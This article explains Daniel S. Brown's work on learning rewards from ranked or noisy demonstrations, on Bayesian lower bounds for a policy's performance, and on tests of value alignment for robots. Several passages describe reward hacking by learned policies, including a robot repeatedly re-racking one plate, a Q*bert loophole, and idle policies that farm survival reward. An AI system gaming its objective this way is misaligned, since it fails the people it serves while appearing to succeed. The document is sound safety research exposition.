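# Daniel S. Brown's research on Bayesian reward learning and alignment verification for robots

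## How can a robot learn a goal from imperfect demonstrations?

Daniel S. Brown is a computer scientist who studies how robots can work out what people want from incomplete or flawed evidence. Brown's CV lists a 2020 PhD from the University of Texas at Austin, advised by Scott Niekum, and then two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, with Anca Dragan and Ken Goldberg. Since 2022, Brown has been an assistant professor at the University of Utah, where they lead the Aligned, Robust, and Interactive Autonomy (ARIA) Lab. The lab works on reward learning, assistive and medical robots, safety, and multi-agent systems.

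People often cannot write down what they want from a robot, but they can demonstrate it or pick the better of two attempts. This evidence is noisy and fits more than one goal, so the robot should be unsure what the person meant. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) divides the lab's research into three parts: maintaining uncertainty about human intent, choosing behavior that is robust to that uncertainty, and asking people for more input to reduce it. Bayesian REX, which estimates a distribution over possible goals, belongs to the first part. Value alignment verification, a way to test whether a robot's goals match a person's, grew out of the same concerns. But a robot first needs a way to infer a goal from flawed demonstrations. Brown worked on this problem as a PhD student, and the main results date from 2019.

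### Policies, rewards and returns

A robot might have the job of moving plates from a sink to a drying rack. The state of the kitchen at each moment includes where the plates are, where the gripper is, and whether anything has broken. A policy is the rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states it passes through, with or without a record of its actions. A reward function scores each state or action. The return of a trajectory is the sum of those scores, often with a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the reward function, the discount factor, and the probability that an action in one state leads to each possible next state (a wet plate may slip). Reinforcement learning searches, mostly by trial and error, for a policy with a high expected return.

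Someone has to supply the reward function, often by measuring a few features of each state, $\phi(s)$, and giving each one a weight, so that $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. The return then depends only on the feature counts, which are the totals of each feature along the trajectory. Suppose the designer gives 10 points for each plate racked and subtracts 50 for each breakage and 0.1 for each second. A run that racks 8 plates in 200 seconds and breaks nothing has a return of 80 − 20 = 60. A run that racks 10 plates in 100 seconds but breaks another has a return of 100 − 50 − 10 = 40, so the slower, more careful run is better under these weights.

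But the robot could also put the same plate into the rack 30 times in 200 seconds, lifting it out in between. That earns 300 − 20 = 280 points and leaves the sink full. Scoring well on the specified or learned reward while failing at what people wanted is called reward hacking. The designer can fix this flaw in the reward, but has no obvious way to know how many others there are.

### Why classical methods stop at the demonstrator's level

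Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, so nobody has to write one by hand. The robot then optimizes that reward. Classical IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, which is reasonable if the demonstrator is good at the task. But suppose a person steers the plate robot with an awkward joystick and stops for five seconds before every plate. A reward that makes this behavior near-optimal has to make stopping worthwhile, so a robot that optimizes it will stop too.

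In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) called the inability to significantly outperform the demonstrator a critical flaw of existing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods. Some methods, such as maximum entropy IRL, tolerate an occasional mistake, but they still infer a reward that justifies what the demonstrator did. Behavioral cloning skips the reward and trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each state, so its performance depends even more directly on the demonstrator's.

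Demonstrations alone are also consistent with many very different rewards. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. Ranking one demonstration above another rules out this reward, which gives every trajectory the same return. A robot can also learn from a ranking what to avoid. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can outperform its demonstrator if it knows which features are good and which are bad, but their method needed people to design the features and label each one as good or bad. Brown and their co-authors tried to get the same information from a ranking of the demonstrations.

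### Learning from a ranking

Brown and his colleagues' algorithm, Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation (T-REX), starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, none of which has to be good. It needs only observations, such as video frames, not a record of the demonstrator's actions.

Training draws two demonstrations at random and cuts a clip of equal length from each. A neural network $\hat r_\theta$ gives every observation in both clips a number, and the sum over a clip is its predicted return, $\hat J$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice from 1952, turns the two returns into a probability that clip $j$ is better than clip $i$:

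$$P(i \prec j) = \frac{\exp \hat J(j)}{\exp \hat J(i) + \exp \hat J(j)}$$

The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability assigned to the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration. If the network predicts a return of 2 for the worse clip and 3 for the better one, the better clip gets a probability of $e^3/(e^2+e^3) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the predictions were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, so training would correct the network much more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the returns, so 102 and 103 give the same loss as 2 and 3.

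Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, far too few to train a network on images, so random clips are taken from each pair to create thousands of examples. Some of these examples are labeled wrongly, because the clip from the worse demonstration sometimes shows better performance.

Once the network has learned a reward function, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, here proximal policy optimization (PPO), searches without human input for a policy that maximizes it. This step can let the learner outperform the demonstrator. If the network has learned that faster forward motion goes with a higher rank, the learned reward may keep rising at speeds that nobody demonstrated, though this has to be tested empirically.

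### What the 2019 experiments found

The first tests used three simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. Each robot's task was to run forward as fast as possible without falling. To get demonstrations of varying quality, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward, saved a copy after every 5 training steps and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each copy. They kept only the worst trajectories (9 to 40, depending on the robot and the test) and ranked them by true return. They gave T-REX the ranking but not the returns. T-REX trained five networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips and averaged their outputs.

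In the poorest set of HalfCheetah demonstrations, the best covered a distance of 12.5, while the T-REX policy learned from them covered 46.9. In Hopper, the best demonstration covered 3.7 and the T-REX policy 15.1, close to the 15.9 covered by an agent trained on the true reward. The exception was Ant, where the best demonstration in the second set covered 54.6 and the T-REX policy 7.3. The learned reward for Ant also correlated less well with the true one. The agents also received a standard penalty on joint effort, so these results don't come from the learned reward alone, though the penalty by itself produced no forward motion.

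The second set of tests used eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. Brown and colleagues hid the score and the number of lives from the network, which could otherwise have learned to read them off the screen. They first ranked the demonstrations by true game score. In a separate test, they showed pairs of videos of the same demonstrations to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, collected six judgments per pair and used the most common answer. The T-REX results are averages over 30 plays for the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance.

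| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranking from true scores | T-REX, ranking from people | Accuracy of people's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
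| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

When the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores, T-REX beat the best one in seven of the eight games. In Breakout, it averaged 221.3, while the best demonstration scored 32. When people ranked the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best one in five games. The accuracy of people's labels doesn't explain these results very well. T-REX did fine in Beam Rider, where 63% of the labels were correct, but scored below the demonstrator in Pong, where 80% were correct.

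Two of the games show why a high score does not guarantee a well-learned goal. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, yet the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration. The researchers found that the policy was using a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games with no clear winner. The setup may have encouraged this, because the program squashed every predicted reward into the range from 0 to 1 before training the policy, and if every frame earns something, a longer game earns more.

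The remaining tests varied the source of the demonstrations and rankings. On Hopper, the researchers randomly swapped neighbors in the ranking and found that T-REX still worked well with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order. They also ranked trajectories by the order in which a learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts are usually better, and got comparable results on most of the MuJoCo tests. For five Atari games, they used recordings of novice human players, ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 550.7 in Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Both of these, like Hero, are maze games with several objectives at once, and the researchers left that kind of task to future work.

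People supplied the demonstrations in one test and the rankings in another, but they did not supply both in any test. A household robot would have to learn from human demonstrations and human rankings together.

### Replacing the ranking with noise

Ranking demonstrations is tedious, and for old recordings there may be nobody available to do it. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which produces a ranking without a person. D-REX first clones the demonstrator's policy, then runs the clone at increasing noise levels $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability that the agent takes a random action instead of following the clone. For Atari, they generated 100 trajectories, 20 at each of five noise levels from 0.02 to 1.0. D-REX labels every run with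 less noise as better than every run with more, and passes the ranked runs to T-REX. Cloning requires the demonstrator's action in each state, so D-REX needs recorded actions, which T-REX can do without.

The labels are reliable only if the demonstrations are better than random behavior and more noise makes the clone perform worse. On the nine tasks the researchers tried, performance fell almost steadily as the noise rose. In the kitchen, a noisier arm would rack fewer plates and break more of them, so the learned reward would correctly favor racked plates and penalize breakages. But random actions would also interrupt the five-second pauses, making them rarer as the noise rose, so D-REX might learn to reward pausing too. Adding noise separates what the demonstrator did consistently from what happens by chance, so the method can mistake a consistent bad habit for part of the goal.

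Brown and colleagues also asked when a learner can be sure of beating its demonstrator at all. For a learned reward that is linear in its features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, they proved that it will if

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible policy under the true reward. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest gap in any expected feature count between the best policy and the learned one, $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of at most 0.01 per state, the last term is already 2, because small errors add up over a long horizon. The closer the demonstrator is to perfect, the less room there is for improvement. Nobody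 can check the condition in practice, since it depends on the true reward, but it explains why the researchers focused on making the learned reward accurate.

They give another argument that rankings help with this. Each preference rules out the reward weights that disagree with it. If these cuts were random, each would remove half of the remaining space on average, and about seven would remove 99%. They concede that random cuts are not feasible, and noisy copies of a single policy may well produce many cuts in nearly the same place.

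In the experiments, D-REX beat the best demonstration in every task but one of the nine. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. On HalfCheetah, D-REX reached a return of 972.9 after learning from a single demonstration with a return of 187.7. On Hopper, it averaged 2,072 with a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL, an existing imitation method, did better. In Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives nearly unlimited points. Without that game, the average gain over the best demonstration on Atari was 39%. To check whether D-REX had learned only a bonus for staying alive, the researchers trained an agent that received one point per time step. D-REX did better than that agent in every game except Pong.

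### A test on surgical cutting

Games and simulated runners have a true score, which makes them convenient but unlike most tasks people want robots to do. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which Brown co-authored, applies the T-REX loss to a physical task. In electrocautery, an electrically heated tool cuts tissue. The robot has to find the point where one piece of tissue attaches to another and cut there. It sees only part of the scene, as a cloud of points from a depth camera.

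The researchers first trained a separate network to compress each point cloud into 256 numbers. The reward network took those numbers and the tool's position as input. They then trained policies in simulation on two tasks. In one, the tool had to touch two spheres in any order. In the other, it had to reach a hidden attachment point, which the robot could locate only from how the pulled-back tissue deformed.

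A deliberately poor motion planner, rather than a surgeon, generated the trajectories, and a formula that rewards closeness to an attachment point ranked them. This let the researchers compare the learned reward with a known correct one. Policies trained on the learned reward clearly outperformed behavioral cloning from the same number of expert demonstrations. They succeeded about 80% of the time on both tasks, compared with 85% and almost 90% for policies trained on the formula itself.

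The sphere task needed 6,525 pairwise preferences to reach that level, and the tissue task needed 815. Test accuracy was a poor indicator of how many preferences a task needed. On the tissue task, the learned reward ordered 79% of test pairs correctly after 407 preferences and 77% after 13,050. In his work on reward misidentification, Brown studies how a reward can predict preferences well and still produce bad behavior.

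Karimi and colleagues then tested the system, without retraining, on a real robot arm and pieces of cow muscle. The policy proposed 200 paths for the tool, the robot followed the one with the highest learned reward, and a hand-written side-to-side motion did the cutting. Five of seven trials succeeded. In the other two, the tool stopped just short of the attachment point. The researchers traced both failures to point clouds that the compression network reconstructed badly, probably because real tissue looks different from simulated tissue. With only seven trials, the success rate is very uncertain (a 95% interval runs from about 29% to 96%), but the failures show that the reward and the policy both depended on a description of the scene that could be wrong without anyone noticing. The researchers left to future work a study of how well non-experts rank such demonstrations.

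Robot reward models have changed since 2019, and a single large vision-language model now typically scores video of many robots and tasks against a written instruction. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, whereas T-REX had 12 ranked demonstrations for each game. They generated the comparisons automatically, for example by running part of a successful video backward. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators of this general kind. The best ones ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter them, but the moment-by-moment scores tracked how far an attempt had run more closely than the actual state of the task.

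## How can a robot estimate how badly it might perform?

T-REX produces a single reward function, although many others would fit the same rankings about as well. Suppose that across a set of video game demonstrations, the players who survive longer also score more. A reward for points and a reward for survival would both fit the ranking, but a player who survives by hiding in a corner without scoring would get a high reward for survival and a low one for points. A robot that has learned only one of these rewards cannot detect the difference. Brown therefore keeps a distribution over reward functions and checks how a policy would perform under the unfavorable ones.

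### A lower bound without a score

High-confidence policy evaluation starts with a policy $\pi$ and a set of demonstrations $D$, and looks for a number $\hat g(\pi, D)$ such that

$$\Pr\big(V^{\pi}_{R^*} \ge \hat g(\pi, D)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $R^*$ is the reward function the person has in mind, $V^{\pi}_{R^*}$ is the policy's expected return under it, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.05$, the true expected return should be at or above the bound at least 95% of the time. A low enough number would always satisfy this, so a useful bound must also be close to the true expected return.

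Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that the usual version of this problem in reinforcement learning is easier, because the evaluator has a record of the rewards and typically knows the policy that earned them. A robot learning from demonstrations has neither piece of information. The Bayesian solution replaces the unknown $R^*$ with many samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence. The 5th percentile of the policy's expected return across those samples is its 0.05 value at risk (0.05-VaR), which serves as the 95% lower bound.

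### The first bounds

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, computes a posterior from demonstrated actions. It assumes that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often:

$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D} \frac{e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{c\,Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

$Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $c$ is the degree of trust in the demonstrator, from 0 for someone acting at random to very large values for an expert. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior gives the posterior, up to a constant.

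Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) then draws the samples. It starts from a set of reward weights, proposes a small random change, and compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new weights. If the new weights are more probable, the chain moves to them. If they are half as probable, it moves with probability one half. After enough steps, the fraction of steps the chain has spent in each region of weights roughly matches that region's posterior probability.

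In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) used such samples to put an upper bound on a policy's loss, which is how far its expected return falls below the best possible policy's. They computed the loss under every sampled reward and took a high percentile, such as the 95th, going slightly higher to allow for the limited number of samples.

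One test used a driving simulator and a single demonstration of safe driving. The method had to rank three policies: one that avoided collisions but preferred the right lane, one that ignored other cars, and one that tried to hit them. The bounds on their losses were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, in the correct order. A simpler bound, based on the worst possible reward regardless of how likely the demonstration made it, ranked the policy that avoided collisions last. That policy's choice of lanes differed most from the demonstration, and the simpler bound gave this difference more weight than the collisions.

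In 200 random grid worlds, where the researchers knew the true reward, the 0.95-VaR bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration. An earlier theoretical bound by Syed and Schapire averaged 142.59 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The newer bound held in 98% of cases, but its reliability depended on choosing $c$ well. When the demonstrator acted randomly 20% of the time and the researchers set $c$ to 50, the method gave the mistakes too much weight and often underestimated the loss.

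The larger problem was computing time. Every proposed reward has its own $Q^*_R$, so the algorithm has to solve the whole MDP again at each step of the chain. That is quick for a grid of 81 cells, but for an Atari game it means training a new agent each time.

### How Bayesian REX avoids solving the task

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) removed this step by learning from a different kind of evidence, pairwise preferences, as T-REX does. Their method is called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX). To measure how well a candidate reward explains a preference, the program only has to add up that reward along the two trajectories, without knowing the best action in any state.

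The method first trains a neural network to compress each observation into 64 features, $\phi(s)$. The training combines the T-REX ranking loss with tasks that need no human labels: predicting which action led from one state to the next, predicting later features, estimating how many steps separate two states, and reconstructing the image. With only 12 demonstrations, the ranking loss alone could lead the network to discard features that matter to the true reward.

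The researchers then freeze the features and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them, so only the 64 weights $w$ in the last layer remain uncertain. Because the features no longer change, the program can compute each demonstration's feature counts, $\Phi_\tau$, once and store them. The posterior is

$$P(w \mid D,\mathcal P) \propto P(w)\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\frac{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j}}}{e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_{\tau_i}}+e^{\beta w^\top\Phi_{\tau_j}}}$$

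where $\mathcal P$ contains the pairs in which trajectory $j$ is better than trajectory $i$, and $\beta$ expresses trust in the labels. This is the Bradley–Terry model again. MCMC samples the weights, always rescaling them so that the vector $w$ has length 1. Without a fixed scale, doubling every weight would double every return, and the bounds would mean nothing.

To evaluate a policy, the researchers run it 100 times and average its feature counts to get $\Phi_\pi$. Its expected return under a sampled reward with weights $w$ is $w^\top\Phi_\pi$, so a single matrix multiplication gives its returns under all the sampled rewards. The lower bound is the $\delta$-quantile of these returns, for example the 5th percentile.

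With 66 preferences, Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in about 5 minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian IRL would need at least 10 hours per sample on a powerful graphics processor, or more than a century for 100,000 samples.

A small example shows why the lower bound can be more informative than the average. Suppose there are two features, points scored and time alive, and MCMC has drawn three sets of weights. Policy A plays the game a little and has feature counts of (10, 10). An idle policy survives for a long time and has counts of (0, 100).

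| Sampled weights (points, time alive) | Return of policy A | Return of idle policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 13 | 40 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 14 | 60 |
| (1.0, −0.1) | 9 | −10 |
| Mean | 12 | 30 |
| Worst case | 9 | −10 |

The idle policy has a much higher mean return than policy A, but its return depends entirely on the weight for time alive, which is positive in some samples but not in others. Policy A's return hardly depends on this weight.

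### Catching a policy that does nothing

Brown and colleagues tested the method on five Atari games, using the same 12 demonstrations per game as in the T-REX experiments. Policies trained on rewards from the posterior beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three. The researchers then checked whether the bounds could rank policies that the method had not produced. For each game, they saved four copies of an agent, A to D, as its true score improved, and added an idle policy.

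In Beam Rider, the bounds for A to D were 7.9, 11.9, 24.9 and 31.5, in the same order as their true scores. The idle policy survived for almost 100,000 steps, until the emulator timed out, and scored nothing. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, far above D's 57.6, so a robot that compared only the means would have preferred it. But its lower bound was −1557.1, because some plausible rewards gave a small penalty for each step, which added up over the long game.

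The method worked less well on Breakout. Of the policies in the table, the one trained on the most probable reward in the posterior played best by far.

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean at first | Bound at first | Bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
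| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

At first, the idle policy's bound of 1.0 was above A's, even though A scored a few points. The best policy got the worst bound, −370.2. None of the demonstrations reached the top layers of bricks, so hitting those bricks could still be bad under the posterior. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is bad or only that the demonstrations didn't cover what it does.

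The researchers then added one trajectory from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one from the idle policy, ranked below them. When they ran MCMC again, the bounds put all six policies in the right order. This correction took only two new trajectories, but both came from policies the researchers were already evaluating, so it doesn't show whether the bound would catch a different loophole that nobody had thought to demonstrate.

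In Seaquest, the bound did not reveal the problem. The idle policy's bound was 842.5, while the highest bound among the other policies was about 25. Adding one ranked trajectory of idle play lowered the idle policy's bound to −578.2. In Enduro and Space Invaders, doing nothing did not prolong the game, and the idle policy had both a low mean and a low bound. Of the three games where the mean was misleading, the bound revealed the problem clearly in one, partially in another and not at all in Seaquest.

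One of the researchers also played some games badly on purpose. In Beam Rider, one player moved and fired but tried to miss, and the method correctly ranked that player below both a good player and an incompetent one. In Space Invaders, a player who hid and scored 0 got a bound of 39.0, while one who shot at every other column and scored 315 got a bound of only 25.9. The hiding player had survived longer, and the order reversed when the researchers compared only the first 600 steps of each game.

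All of these Atari results concern rankings. The learned returns are not in game points, so nobody can directly check whether a policy's true return exceeds its bound 95% of the time. The grid worlds in the 2017 work allowed that check.

The researchers also tried two common substitutes for a posterior, an ensemble of five T-REX networks and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to produce varied predictions. The ensemble gave the idle policy a very low bound in Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed, but in Beam Rider it gave the strong policy D a worse bound than the weak policy A. Dropout gave the idle policy the highest bound in Breakout and Seaquest.

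### When ordinary Bayesian IRL works better

Speed matters less if the task is small enough to solve repeatedly. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian IRL and Bayesian REX on 100 random 6-by-6 grid worlds, measuring how much return the learned policy lost compared with the best possible one. Bayesian IRL did better when all the demonstrations were optimal. With 20 demonstrations, its average loss was 0.009, compared with 0.034 for Bayesian REX, which had to create preferences by ranking the demonstrations above random behavior.

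Bayesian IRL also had the lower loss when it received 5 optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX received 5 ranked random ones (0.033 against 0.421). An optimal action is evidence about every alternative the demonstrator could have taken, whereas two ranked trajectories give only one comparison. With 10 of each, the losses were about equal. But when both methods received 20 ranked random trajectories, Bayesian IRL treated poor behavior as a guide to the goal, and its loss was 3.078, against 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

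### What the 95% depends on

The bound depends on the quality of the posterior. Brown and colleagues state that it relies on good features, accurate preferences and a Markov chain that has explored the posterior properly. The features are probably the hardest to check. If none of a kitchen robot's 64 features registers a hairline crack in a plate, no set of weights can penalize cracking plates. None of the sampled rewards will account for the damage, so the bound will be wrong despite its stated confidence level. The researchers left the detection of missing features to future work.

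The estimate also depends on the prior and the preference model. The Atari experiments excluded any weights that gave the lowest-ranked demonstration a negative return. This helped reinforcement learning work, but it may also have favored reward functions that give a small positive reward at every step, which an idle policy exploits. The Bradley–Terry model treats labeling errors as random and more likely when two returns are close. If a person always confuses long games with good ones, more labels will make the posterior narrower without making it more accurate.

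In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared treating only the last layer as uncertain with their subspace method, which lets the weights of the whole network vary, but only along 200 directions. The subspace method updates a bell-shaped posterior over those directions after each new preference. Across 12 simulated control tasks with 60 preference queries each, the two approaches learned preferences about equally well, and the small difference was not statistically significant. But last-layer sampling took about 780 minutes, compared with 12 for the subspace method.

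This is compatible with the 5 minutes reported for Bayesian REX, which ran MCMC once on a fixed set of preferences with stored feature counts. In the 2026 experiments, last-layer sampling had to run a new chain on all the data after every answer. The extra computing time therefore matters most for a robot that keeps asking questions. Zhou and Biyik mostly used simulated labels. With labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods they tried predicted preferences well, possibly because the workers wanted different things. Zhou and Biyik did not test whether either posterior gives reliable lower bounds on a policy's return.

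### Three uses of uncertainty

A robot can take the bad cases into account while it is choosing a policy, instead of checking for them afterwards. Brown and co-authors proposed this in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), or BROIL, which maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[V^\pi_R\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V^\pi_R\big]$$

The first term is the policy's average return over the posterior. The second, conditional value at risk, is its average return over the worst share of sampled rewards. The size of that share is set by $\alpha$. In the example above, if the worst share is one sample in three, policy A scores $9 + 3\lambda$ and the idle policy $40\lambda - 10$, so BROIL selects A whenever $\lambda$ is below about 0.51. In the experiments, this mixture performed better overall than methods that used only the average or only the worst case. For small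 tasks with known transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), or PG-BROIL, instead improves the policy in small steps, which also works with continuous states and unknown dynamics.

A robot can also use the bounds to decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Brown and Niekum gave the example of a hospital robot learning to lift patients out of bed, which could request more demonstrations until the bound on its loss was acceptably low. In 2024, Brown presented a test of whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations. In the earlier grid-world results, the average bound on loss fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, so a robot with a tolerance of 0.2 would typically stop between five and nine demonstrations. If the robot placed too much confidence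 in a careless demonstrator, it would stop too early.

Brown's collaborators have used a surgical robot's uncertainty about its next movement, rather than about the goal, to decide when a person should take over. Thompson, Koe and colleagues (2025), in *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained five networks to predict how a robot should move a piece of tissue into a given shape. The amount of disagreement between the networks predicted failure poorly. The change in disagreement after the first movement worked much better, because disagreement usually fell more sharply in runs that succeeded. In 40 trials on chicken and cow tissue, the robot would have failed 21 times on its own. An alarm based on disagreement about position caught 19 of those cases, and a person took over by remote control, which cut the failure rate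 from 52.5% to 5%. The alarm also went off in 4 of the 19 trials that the robot could have completed alone. When the researchers reused the alarm's threshold for a two-armed task, the alarm went off in 7 of 10 trials, and the robot needed help in one.

In a follow-up, *Agreement Volatility* (2025), Thompson, Jordan and colleagues also addressed when the robot should take back control. Their new measure of uncertainty reduced reliance on human intervention by 10% compared with a method based only on the variance of the predictions. It can also show the surgeon which parts of the tissue make the robot uncertain.

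## How can a person test whether a robot shares their values?

A hospital that buys a finished robot may not know how the manufacturer trained it, and may have no ranked demonstrations to compute a bound from. The hospital needs a short test that works on any robot. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) call this a "driver's test" in *Value Alignment Verification* and study how few questions it can contain. They define a person's values as a reward function, so the test has to show whether the robot behaves well under that function.

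### What counts as aligned

Brown and colleagues define a policy $\pi'$ as $\epsilon$-value aligned with a person's reward function $R$ in a given environment if

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the highest expected return any policy can earn from state $s$, and $V^{\pi'}_R(s)$ is the expected return of the robot's policy from that state. If $\epsilon$ is 5 and the best policy would earn 60 points from some state of the kitchen, the robot has to earn at least 55 from there. It also has to stay within 5 points of the best policy in every other state, including ones it rarely reaches. Exact alignment means $\epsilon = 0$.

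The tester does not have to learn the robot's whole reward function, because some changes to it, such as doubling every reward, don't affect behavior. The tester also knows the right answers in advance, so they can prepare one set of questions and reuse it for every robot. An algorithm that learns a robot's reward has to start again with each robot.

### The aligned reward polytope

One obvious test is to list every reward function under which the person's best policy is optimal, then check whether the robot's reward is on the list. Ng and Russell described this list, the consistent reward set, in 2000. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the set consists of all weights $w$ that satisfy

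$$w^\top\big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) \ge 0$$

for every state $s$, every action $a$ that the person's policy might take there, and every alternative $b$. $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted feature counts from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the person's policy afterwards.

But the all-zero reward, which fits any demonstrations, also satisfies all of these inequalities, since $0 \ge 0$. A robot with that reward could smash plates instead of racking them and still pass. Other rewards on the boundary of the set cause the same problem, because equality can mean the robot is indifferent between a good action and a bad one.

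Brown and colleagues therefore compare only optimal actions with suboptimal ones and replace $\ge$ with $>$. The weights that satisfy these strict inequalities form the aligned reward polytope. If each difference in feature counts is a row of a matrix $\Delta$, the robot passes the test when its weights $w'$ satisfy $\Delta w' > 0$.

For an invented example, suppose a kitchen robot's reward depends on how many dry tiles and how many wet tiles it crosses, and the test matrix is

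$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

In the first row, the good action replaces one wet tile with a dry one. In the second, it avoids a wet tile without adding a dry one.

| Robot's weights (dry, wet) | Row 1 | Row 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | 2 | 3 | Pass |
| (1, 2) | −1 | −2 | Fail |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | Fail |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | Fail |

The last robot's weights are in the consistent reward set, but its reward doesn't depend on whether a tile is wet, so it might walk through a puddle when it could go around. The first robot passes even if the person's weights are (−1, −10), because both sets of weights lead to good choices in this kitchen.

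The proof that passing the test is enough has two steps. First, if the robot's weights pass, no single departure from the person's policy would earn the robot more reward, so that policy is also optimal under the robot's reward. Second, because the inequalities are strict, every action that is suboptimal under the person's reward is also suboptimal under the robot's, so a robot that maximizes its own reward will never take one.

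The theorem guarantees that a robot that passes the test is aligned, but an aligned robot can still fail. Suppose a person is equally happy with two routes and dislikes a third. A robot that always takes the first route behaves perfectly, but if it ranks the second route below the third, it violates one of the inequalities and fails the test.

### Four kinds of question

Brown and colleagues proved that a tester can use any of four kinds of query to verify exact alignment. For a reward with $k$ features, the number of queries of each kind is as follows:

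| What the robot reveals | Queries needed |
|---|---|
| Its reward weights | 1 |
| Its reward at chosen states | At most $k$ |
| Its expected returns from chosen states and actions | At most $k(d+1)$ |
| Its preferences between pairs of trajectories | Logarithmic, if the trajectories are random |

The rewards at $k$ suitable states give the tester $k$ equations to solve for the $k$ feature weights. The tester can calculate these rewards from expected returns, because the reward in a state equals the expected return from taking an action there minus the discounted return expected from the next state. Each reward takes one query for the action and up to $d$ more for the next states, where $d$ is the largest number of states that an action can lead to. With 10 features and 4 possible next states, the tester needs at most 50 queries.

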